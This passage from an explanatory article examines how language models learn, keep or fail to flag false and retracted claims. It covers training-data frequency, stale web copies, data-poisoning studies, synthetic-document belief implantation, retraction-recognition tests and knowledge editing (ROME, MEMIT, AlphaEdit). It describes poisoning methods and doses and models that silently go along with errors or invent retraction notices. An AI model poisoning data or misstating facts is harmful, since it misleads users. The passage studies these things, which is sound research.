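In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans measured the result with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly. Developers now train models further to give accurate answers, so these scores are long out of date, but pretraining still works the same way.

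### Claims and notices in the loss

Suppose a model's training data contains 100 sentences about an invented drug. Of these, 95 continue "In trials, the drug" with "reduced fatigue" and five continue it with "had no effect". If the model gives the first continuation a probability of *p* and the second 1 − *p*, its loss on these sentences is

−95 log *p* − 5 log(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* is 0.95. The model predicts best by matching the frequencies, even if the five sentences are the correct ones.

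Now suppose a journal retracts the main trial and publishes a notice: "The editors have retracted this article because of concerns about the data." The notice contains neither continuation, so the best value of *p* is still 0.95. The model learns from the notice that the word "retracted" tends to appear near the paper's title. But it can still predict "reduced fatigue", because learning one pattern doesn't increase the loss on the other. If the title states the paper's finding, as many medical titles do, the notice even adds another text that pairs the drug with the effect.

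Real models generalise from related text as well as tracking how often a claim appears, so a model that has learned a lot of pharmacology might give an implausible claim less weight than its frequency would suggest. But repetitions of the claim can far outnumber corrections, because a journal publishes one short retraction notice while news stories, reviews and years of citations repeat the claim, and few of the later citations mention the retraction.

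True answers often have an advantage in such a count, because people make different mistakes. If half of the texts give the right answer and the rest are split equally among five wrong ones, each wrong answer appears in only 10% of the texts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that a model can therefore look truthful in some tests when it is only matching how often each answer appears. People who repeat a discredited claim, however, tend to give the same wrong answer. For example, courts that repeated the false reoffending rate mostly used the same phrase, "frightening and high".

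The variety of texts that repeat a claim also matters. In *Believe It or Not*, a study mainly about ways to edit what a model knows, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on many generated documents that all treated a chosen claim as true, a method called *synthetic document finetuning*. One of their false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They usually generated 40,000 documents per claim, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3.

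To test the effect of variety, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim in indirect tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. A widely reported paper produces similarly varied texts, whereas copies of a retraction notice are nearly identical.

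### Old copies of corrected pages

Many copies of a web page never receive the corrections made to the original. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a large public archive that saves web pages in successive snapshots. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) examined how old the text in a model's training data really is.

They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's *perplexity* on each version. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a low value means the model predicts the text well. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

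The RedPajama models had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in their training data, but their effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in 2019. Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for such gaps. New Common Crawl snapshots contained much old text, and deduplication programs missed copies with small differences. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still learned Wikipedia text from copies on other sites, and its effective cutoff was around January 2020.

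Repetition can also favour a particular version. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, had an effective cutoff of March 2020.

These results suggest that a correction can appear well before a model's official cutoff and still have little influence. If a Wikipedia editor removes a citation to a retracted paper, the old page may survive on dozens of other sites and in earlier snapshots. A journal page with "RETRACTED" added to the title is nearly identical to the original, so a program that removes duplicates could keep both versions or only the uncorrected one, depending on its settings.

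### Vegetative electron microscopy

Researchers have traced one error from old journals into language models. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a 2022 paper. No such technique exists. One publisher later corrected the phrase in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique.

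Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably arose twice. Software digitising two papers from the 1950s read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". Decades later the phrase appeared in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

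Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets from the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT didn't. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

A model that completes a snippet with the phrase has learned it, but may not use it when someone asks about microscopy. The completion also doesn't prove that chatbots wrote the later papers, although the phrase became more common in the 2020s. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

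The corrections were slow and inconsistent. Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper two years after publication. Retraction Watch reports that Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a different paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. A filter that deleted every text containing the phrase would also delete news stories that explain the mistake.

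### How much false text does it take?

A very small share of false text can change a model's answers. In one test in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. The model produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on the original data.

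The share is tiny, but a million tokens is still roughly 2,000 articles. Most retracted papers never get that much coverage, though a famous one might. Slocum and colleagues found that their models typically began to accept a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The amounts are similar, though one team pretrained its models and the other fine-tuned them.

Alber and colleagues' corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for models fine-tuned on false medical examples. Few questions on a general exam depend on any particular false claim, so a good score is weak evidence that a model hasn't absorbed one.

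Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested how the effect depends on the dose of slanted text and on later training. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured the effect by checking which of two sentences, identical except for swapped brand names, each model gave a higher probability. They then fine-tuned the models to act as assistants, using data without the slanted passages, and tested them again.

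The table shows how much more often the models preferred the favoured brand than clean models of the same size did, in percentage points.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% slanted text, after pretraining | 0.1% slanted text, after pretraining | 0.001%, after fine-tuning | 0.1%, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
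| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the lowest dose, 0.001% of training tokens, pretraining affected the largest model most. One likely reason is that Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text. The largest model had about 52 billion training tokens, so its dose was about 520,000 tokens, while the smallest model's was 26,000. The number of times a claim appears in the training data may therefore matter more than its share of the data.

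Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the largest model, but a slight preference between two aircraft makers is probably easier to remove than a medical claim that hundreds of papers present as established. The test also measured only the models' preferences, so it can't show whether the slanted passages left other traces in the weights.

Ordinary data cleaning would not reliably have caught the slanted passages, because the usual filters screen for poor writing, repetition and text in the wrong language, not false statements. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the slanted claims.

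A false claim can also cause mistakes that don't look like the claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained eight models on a false capital city and then tested them on a game in which their answers to several questions selected a card. All eight became less accurate, by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, but it chose the card for the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so most of its additional mistakes were other wrong cards. This can happen when some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, and together they point to a third city. Someone who checked only whether the model named the false capital would miss those mistakes.

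### Do models give more weight to reliable sources?

A careful reader believes a good reference book more readily than an anonymous post, and models can learn a weak version of this habit. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, each standing for a different source.

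In the first stage, the training data also included questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with the first source and contradicted the second. If the second source identified "abc" as Socrates, for example, the answers about "abc" described somebody else. In the next stage, the model learned new aliases from both sources without questions. When the researchers tested it, the model answered better about the people identified by the reliable source, even though nothing in the second stage showed which source was right.

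The difference was small, though larger in bigger models. The model also partly absorbed statements from the unreliable source. In one test, it learned more from a source it had never encountered than from the reliable one. This suggests it had learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favor the reliable one, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain the result.

They also ran a version in which the statements used "is" or "is not" instead of the tags. When asked to name the person behind an alias, the model was more likely to give the name from an "is" statement than from an "is not" statement. But the "is" statements had no such advantage on questions about the person's life, such as which country they had lived in. The model had evidently connected the alias to the person even from "is not" statements. A sentence denying that a drug reduces fatigue might similarly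 strengthen the link between the drug and fatigue.

Another theory is that models learn to imitate truthful authors as a group. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that accurate authors tend to share features such as a formal style and agreement with certain facts. A model could use those features to work out what kind of author it is imitating and answer as such an author would.

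To test this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Human judges then rated its answers to other questions about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 31.7% to 58.0%, or fell to 6.7% when the model was fine-tuned on false answers instead. The model can't have learned the new answers from the training examples, so something more general must have changed.

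Part of the improvement may come from learning to answer "no", which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a different set of questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised accuracy only from 54.2% to 59.4%, an increase within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each symbol had a right meaning and a wrong one. When some authors were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong, a model could use an author's record on some symbols to predict how that author would use others. When each author was right about different symbols, the models' results were much less consistent.

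This kind of learning should help most with myths that mainly unreliable authors repeat. It could make a model more likely to repeat claims from retracted papers, which often come from the same journals as good research and have the same style. *The Lancet* published both Wakefield's paper and the Surgisphere study of hydroxychloroquine. Careful authors may also have cited a paper for years before its retraction, and a model that imitates them will tend to repeat what they wrote.

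Credible names alone seem to matter little. Slocum and colleagues revised their false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none, and found no clear difference in how well the model learned the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday wording did weaken learning on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. The names only looked credible, whereas the tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues perfectly predicted which statements were correct.

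Repetition in a prompt can also override a model's preference for certain sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting information from sources they usually ranked differently. Repeating the less favoured source's information could reverse the preference. Instructions in the prompt did not fully prevent this, but additional fine-tuning made the models less sensitive to repetition.

### Training on documents labelled false

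A retraction notice might have more influence if every copy of the paper, and every article that repeated its findings, began with a warning. Slocum and colleagues tried something close to this in an experiment reported in an appendix. They began every training document with a sentence explaining that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models "believe something false". In another version, they added a longer warning that identified the untrue parts.

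The warnings clearly weakened the model's acceptance of only the most obviously false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on its acceptance of more plausible ones, including invented recent events and a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. A more conspicuous warning, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

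When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified the warnings and classified the documents as false. But answering that question is a separate process from learning from the documents. In training, the model still has to predict every sentence after the warning, and learning the false claim makes those sentences easier to predict. The warning is one more passage to learn, and it doesn't reverse the changes that the other sentences make to the weights.

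Only one change completely prevented the model from learning the claims. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations, each beginning with an instruction that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer gave answers that fitted the claims. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The model could also have copied the facts from the instruction, which would have left it less to learn, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the false facts and the model still learned them.

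These warnings marked a document as false, but unlike good corrections, the training documents didn't argue for the true answer. In the loss calculation above, sentences stating that the drug "had no effect" lower *p*, while a warning that the trial is unreliable does not. A correction that states the right answer and appears in many texts might therefore work much better than a warning.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

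The experiment with warnings used fine-tuning, which is more concentrated than pretraining. Half of the training documents were about one false claim, and they came after the rest of the model's training. In pretraining, the same 20 million tokens would be spread among trillions of others, including some text that contradicts the claim. Developers would then fine-tune the model as an assistant, a step that greatly reduced the slant in Graf and colleagues' largest models.

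Narrow fine-tuning also has side effects that pretraining probably would not. In Slocum and colleagues' first attempts, models mentioned the false claim in answers to barely related questions. One model that had learned a false story about a drug for a nerve disease brought up the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Adding an equal number of ordinary web pages to the training data reduced the problem, as did putting a special marker at the start of each false document. The experiments therefore don't show how many documents it would take to establish a claim in pretraining, or how often the model would then bring it up.

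The finding that warnings do little is more likely to carry over to pretraining, which uses the same kind of loss and also trains the model to predict the text after a warning. Early in pretraining, warnings may have even less effect, since the model can't yet interpret them. But pretraining data also contains thousands of real retraction notices, along with articles that explain what was wrong with the papers. A model might learn from these to discount papers labelled as retracted, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned to discount an unreliable source. They also found a weak version of this effect in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same scientific papers, with retraction labels in only one dataset, and ask both about the retracted findings.

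## Do models know which claims have been withdrawn?

Existing models rarely mention the retraction when researchers ask them about papers that journals retracted years ago. The main tests cover models released in 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The tested models answered from memory, without a web search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they?* explains that even chatbots that can search don't do so for every question. Searching is slow and expensive, so an automatic system decides when to do it, and companies don't disclose how. Users therefore can't assume that a chatbot looked up a paper before describing it.

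### Grading retracted papers

For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted most of them and had corrected, replaced or questioned most of the rest. The researchers picked famous papers because a model was most likely to have learned about their problems.

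In September 2024 they gave the titles and abstracts to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released that July. They asked it to grade each paper 30 times on the four-point scale the UK uses to assess university research. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a correction. About 73% of the papers had an average grade between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading").

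Only eight of the papers drew their first serious criticism after the model's knowledge cutoff of October 2023, so late retractions can't explain the result. The model did respond to retraction notices in the prompt. For two other papers, the researchers accidentally submitted the notice instead of the abstract, and the model's grades averaged 1.01 and 1.13.

Grading is an indirect test, since a model might have information about a retraction and leave it out of its response. So the researchers took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true.

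| GPT-4o mini's answer | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True, or probably true | 43.8% |
| Supported by research | 9.5% |
| Partly true | 13.0% |
| Controversial | 4.8% |
| Uncertain | 6.2% |
| Not true, or not established | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 7.0% |
| False | 1.1% |

About two thirds of the answers were at least partly favourable, though not all of these were mistakes. The researchers left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, but other evidence could still support some of the remaining claims, such as that unmown lawns attract more pollinators in May. The clearest error concerned the supposed earliest species of cheetah, whose only fossil was a forgery. The journal retracted the paper in 2012.

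The answers also varied between attempts. GPT-4o mini called 38 of the claims true at least once, but it also called five of those unproven or untrue at least once. Someone who asked about one of those five only once could have gotten either answer.

The model consistently doubted only five claims, three of which were about Covid-19 and involved ivermectin, face masks or vaccination. OpenAI may have trained the model to be careful about these subjects, but many people have also argued against such claims online, while far fewer have written about the forged cheetah. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates that only 30% of the relevant documents in Dolma, a large public training dataset, support ivermectin as a Covid-19 treatment.

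### Asking about the retraction

A more direct test is to ask a model whether a journal has retracted the paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models from 2025 this way, without internet access, on 161 of the same famous papers. Journals had retracted all 161 before October 2023, at least nine months before any of these models' knowledge cutoffs.

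Of the 161 retractions, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). The models tended to recognise the same ones. All three recognised 14 of them, compared with about 0.5 expected if their answers had been independent (161 × 0.18 × 0.16 × 0.12). Asking several models therefore helps less than one might hope, and all three missed 125 of the retractions.

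Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, its explanation was often wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to data fabrication and doubts about reproducibility, but the journal's notice described inaccuracies in how the paper reported its materials, measurements and data processing. The journal volume numbers the models cited were almost always wrong.

Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals. Given the titles and abstracts, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 28 times and gave the correct answer 48,803 times. The models gave elaborate evidence for some of the false alarms, in this test or a second one with full texts. For one valid mathematics paper, a model produced a full retraction notice from the wrong journal, with accusations of plagiarism and a reference to COPE's guidelines.

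Retractions are so rare that even a low false alarm rate can make most of a model's warnings wrong. Suppose someone uses a model to check 100,000 papers, of which journals have retracted 200 (0.2%). A model that flags 18% of retracted papers would catch 36 of them. At the false alarm rate in Thelwall's test, it would also flag about 57 valid papers, so about 57 of its 93 warnings would be wrong. The model would probably do worse in practice, since most retracted papers are much less famous than the ones in the test.

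The prompt may have lowered the recognition rates because it told the models to answer from the paper's "title and abstract". The models justified many of their negative answers by saying that the text didn't mention a retraction. A model that followed the instruction literally would have ignored anything it remembered about the paper.

The rates could also be too high. Many famous retracted papers make surprising or controversial claims, so a model might label one as retracted based on its claims alone. This would explain some of the wrong reasons and some of the agreement between models, since they all saw the same abstracts. The valid papers don't rule this out because they were ordinary articles. A better test would use unretracted papers that are just as famous and controversial, and would prompt the models to use everything they know.

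Tests of whether models invent references don't show whether they know which claims have been withdrawn, either. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked models for references to support biomedical passages, then checked whether the papers existed and the details were right, but a retracted paper can pass both checks. This matters because many researchers now write with AI. The article cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI use in the writing.

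### Race and medicine

Medical schools and clinics have long used some false ideas about race, and a few of these were built into formulas. Doctors estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. One widely used formula raised the result by about 16% if the patient was Black, which made the kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients can generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when the estimate falls to 20. With the adjustment, an estimate of 18 became 21, so a Black patient had to wait longer to qualify. In September 2021 an American task force recommended a formula that doesn't use race.

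Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions about race-based medicine, five times each, between May and August 2023. Every model repeated debunked claims in some answers. When asked how to calculate kidney function, both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race, and sometimes justified this with false statements about Black people's muscle mass.

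Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, the month of the task force's recommendation, so it included little text written after the change. Timing doesn't explain all the errors, because all four models also described differences in thickness between Black and white skin, although a study had found none in 2000.

The wording of a question sometimes determined whether the answer was wrong. No model brought up race when the researchers asked how to calculate lung capacity, but the models gave race-based answers when asked how to calculate it for a Black man or woman. GPT-4 put normal values for Black people 10% to 15% lower than for white people. The models did best on the most notorious claim, that white people have larger brains. None endorsed it, and some answers called such ideas racist.

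These models are long out of date, and Bard could search the web, so its answers may not have come from memory alone. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* found a related problem in two newer models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, after examining 36,000 descriptions they wrote of invented patients. For 14 of 18 diseases, o3-mini misrepresented the share of patients from at least one racial group by more than 20%, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 16. A model could therefore answer all nine of Omiye and colleagues' questions correctly and still reproduce racial stereotypes when writing about patients.

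### Overruled cases

Models can fail to recognise that a court has overruled a case even when they are given the text of the ruling. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later decision and asked which case or cases it had overruled, a task that tests reading more than memory.

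Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 71%. The other three models scored between 1% and 33%. Some wrong answers were incomplete, such as naming only one of the two cases that *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled in 1991. Others named a case that the overruling decision only cited or didn't mention. One model gave an impossible answer, that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

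The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 got 75% right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42%, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. Both models were always right when asked the reverse, whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. They could answer that from the dates alone, so a perfect score shows little about whether they understood the decisions.

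GPT-5 identified the overruled case in 82% of the decisions from 1954 onwards, but in only 35% of those from before 1882. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older legal language is harder for models and rarer in their training data. GPT-5 may also have remembered some of the modern cases from textbooks and articles. If so, the gap between old and new cases should be larger when a model answers without the text.

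### Bixonimania

In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review). The preprints contained obvious jokes, including thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one said the whole paper was made up.

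Chatbots soon treated the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted it. Some questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how false information gets into models through Common Crawl, but the first answers probably came too soon for this to explain them. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint in late April. Developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. Copilot bases many of its answers on Bing searches, so it probably found the blog posts or a preprint online. A chatbot that couldn't search might have treated the name in the question as real.

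In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned blue light. She also said that chatbots use current information from the internet.

Models trained later could have learned about the disease from the same pages, or from a peer-reviewed article that cited one of the preprints. The journal *Cureus* retracted that article in March 2026. Someone would have to ask a model the same questions with search turned off to find out what it has learned.

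### Knowing without correcting

A model that doesn't mention a retraction may not know about it, or it may know and not bring it up. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, show how large the second problem can be. They wrote 300 requests that each contained a factual error, such as asking for a summary of the speech in which Einstein accepted the Nobel Prize for relativity. (He won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect.)

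The researchers first presented each error on its own. Then they put it in a routine task with background (for example, that the user was a graduate student writing a thesis), a required format and an instruction that discouraged extra comments. Most of the eight models they tested came out in late 2025.

| Model | Errors corrected when presented alone | Errors corrected within a task |
|---|---|---|
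| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

All the models corrected fewer errors within a task than when the errors were presented alone, but the size of the drop depended little on how many they corrected alone. GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, corrected the same share of errors presented alone, but Llama corrected five times as many as GPT-5.1 within tasks.

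The test was demanding. A model told not to add comments is partly following instructions when it leaves out a correction. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten versions of each task, and the models typically took one to four attempts to go along with an error. The table seems to count an error as uncorrected if the model went along with it in any attempt, so the models may correct more errors in a single ordinary request than the table suggests.

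The researchers tested whether Qwen3.5-9B still registered the errors it left uncorrected by measuring the probabilities it gave the false words. These were about the same in both settings. This is limited evidence, since the words themselves were the same and an unusual phrase can be improbable without being false. The model's behaviour is more convincing, because it had corrected every one of these errors when it saw them alone.

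When told to check facts, Qwen3.5-9B corrected only about 20% of the errors it had previously let pass. Researchers also calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity when it corrected errors and when it didn't, then added that difference to its activity as it wrote. With this change, the model corrected 58% of those errors, but its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 78% to 61%.

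This kind of problem could partly explain why GPT-4o mini didn't mention retractions when grading papers. It can't be the whole explanation, because the model also endorsed many of the papers' claims when asked about them directly. Models could also usually recognise the errors in Chen and colleagues' test, whereas Thelwall's three models recognised fewer than one in five retractions.

The two problems compound each other. If a model recognised 18% of well-known retractions when asked, as GPT OSS did, and lost the same share of its corrections within tasks as GPT-5.1, it would mention only about 2% of the retractions during routine work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's smaller loss, it would mention about 12%. These results are only illustrative, because the rates come from different models and different kinds of fact. But at GPT-5.1's rate, even a model that recognised every retraction when asked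 would mention only about a tenth of them during routine work, so teaching models which claims have been withdrawn would not be enough.

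## Can knowledge editing overwrite a withdrawn claim?

Retraining a large model every time a journal retracts a paper would be far too expensive. Knowledge editing is a cheaper alternative, meant to change one answer and leave everything else the same. Some methods calculate a change to a few of the weights directly, while others fine-tune the model on text that states the new answer. Both can often replace one short answer with another, but a retraction usually requires more than that.

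### How ROME changes a fact

The best-known direct method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. Meng, Bau and colleagues first looked for the part of a model that supplies a fact (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). Each token has a list of numbers, called a vector, which passes through dozens of layers. In each layer, a component called attention copies information between tokens, and another, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately.

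The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity as it predicted "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the vectors for the subject of each prompt (here, "The Space Needle"), which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original vector for one token in one layer. Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs in the middle layers.

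ROME therefore changes one matrix, W, in a middle-layer MLP, and treats it as a store of keys and values. When the model reaches the last token of "drug X", the MLP produces a vector k, the key. It multiplies k by W to get another vector, the value, which carries information about the drug to later layers. Suppose a model completes "The effect of drug X on mortality is" with "a reduction", and an editor wants the answer to be "negligible". There are three steps:

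1. Find the key. Run short random texts that end in "drug X" through the model, and average the keys they produce to get k.
2. Find the new value. Search for a vector v that makes the model answer "negligible" when it replaces the MLP's output, but changes the model's general description of drug X as little as possible.
3. Change the matrix. Calculate the smallest change to W that makes k produce v, where "smallest" means the one that least disturbs the values for other keys.

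The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the new value and the current one. The matrix C summarises the keys in a large sample of Wikipedia text. The symbol ⁻¹ marks an inverse and ᵀ a transpose. Multiplying W′ by k cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v.

The formula also shows how an edit can affect other facts. If drug Y has the key q, its value changes by the same gap multiplied by

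s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

If the two keys are unrelated, s is close to zero and drug Y's value barely changes. If s is 0.2, drug Y's value moves a fifth as much as drug X's, and the model may become less likely to say that drug Y works, even though it does.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 edits that each replace a true statement with a false one. After an edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, it gave the right answer a higher probability than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

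### Editing many facts

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, a method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires an exact match for its one new value, while MEMIT finds the best compromise among many. In each layer, its change to the matrix is

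Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of the facts to change, K₀ contains the keys of the facts to keep, and R is the gap between the new values and the current ones.

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones, so each batch of edits slightly alters facts that should have stayed the same, and the damage accumulates. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the change, Δ, by a matrix P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the values for the facts in K₀ do not change. In practice the protection is incomplete, because K₀ comes from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and the calculation treats small overlaps as zero.

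Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME. The last two scores are poor, since ranking the old and new answers at random would give 50%. Even with AlphaEdit, accuracy on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

### What should replace a retracted finding?

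All three methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and they need a new object to replace the old one. Debunking usually provides one. If a large later trial found that drug X doesn't reduce deaths, "negligible" is a fair replacement. But if the journal retracted the original trial because nobody could verify its data, "negligible" is also unsupported. An editor could use "unknown" instead, which is closer to contraction, but the standard tests replace one definite answer with another, so they don't show how well this would work.

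Editing a denial into a model can make it produce the claim being denied. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. After this edit, models also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the researchers instead edited in the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the models completed the positive version with "English" as well. All nine methods they tested failed on negated questions in all four datasets. The methods also did much worse when models were asked whether the new fact was true or false.

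The tests used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which may handle negation poorly anyway, but the design of the editing methods also helps explain the failure. These methods change what the model computes at the last token of the name, before it processes "is" or "is not". Editing in "drug X does not lower mortality" could therefore strengthen the link between drug X and lower mortality. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned a model on "is not" statements.

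### Related facts

If the trial of drug X was unreliable, the model's answers about the recommended dose, the guidelines that cite the trial and the later studies that used drug X as a comparison may also need to change. Even the same fact stated in reverse needs its own edit. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME must edit "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". After one edit, a model's answers about drug X could omit the claim that it lowers mortality, while its lists of drugs that lower mortality still include drug X.

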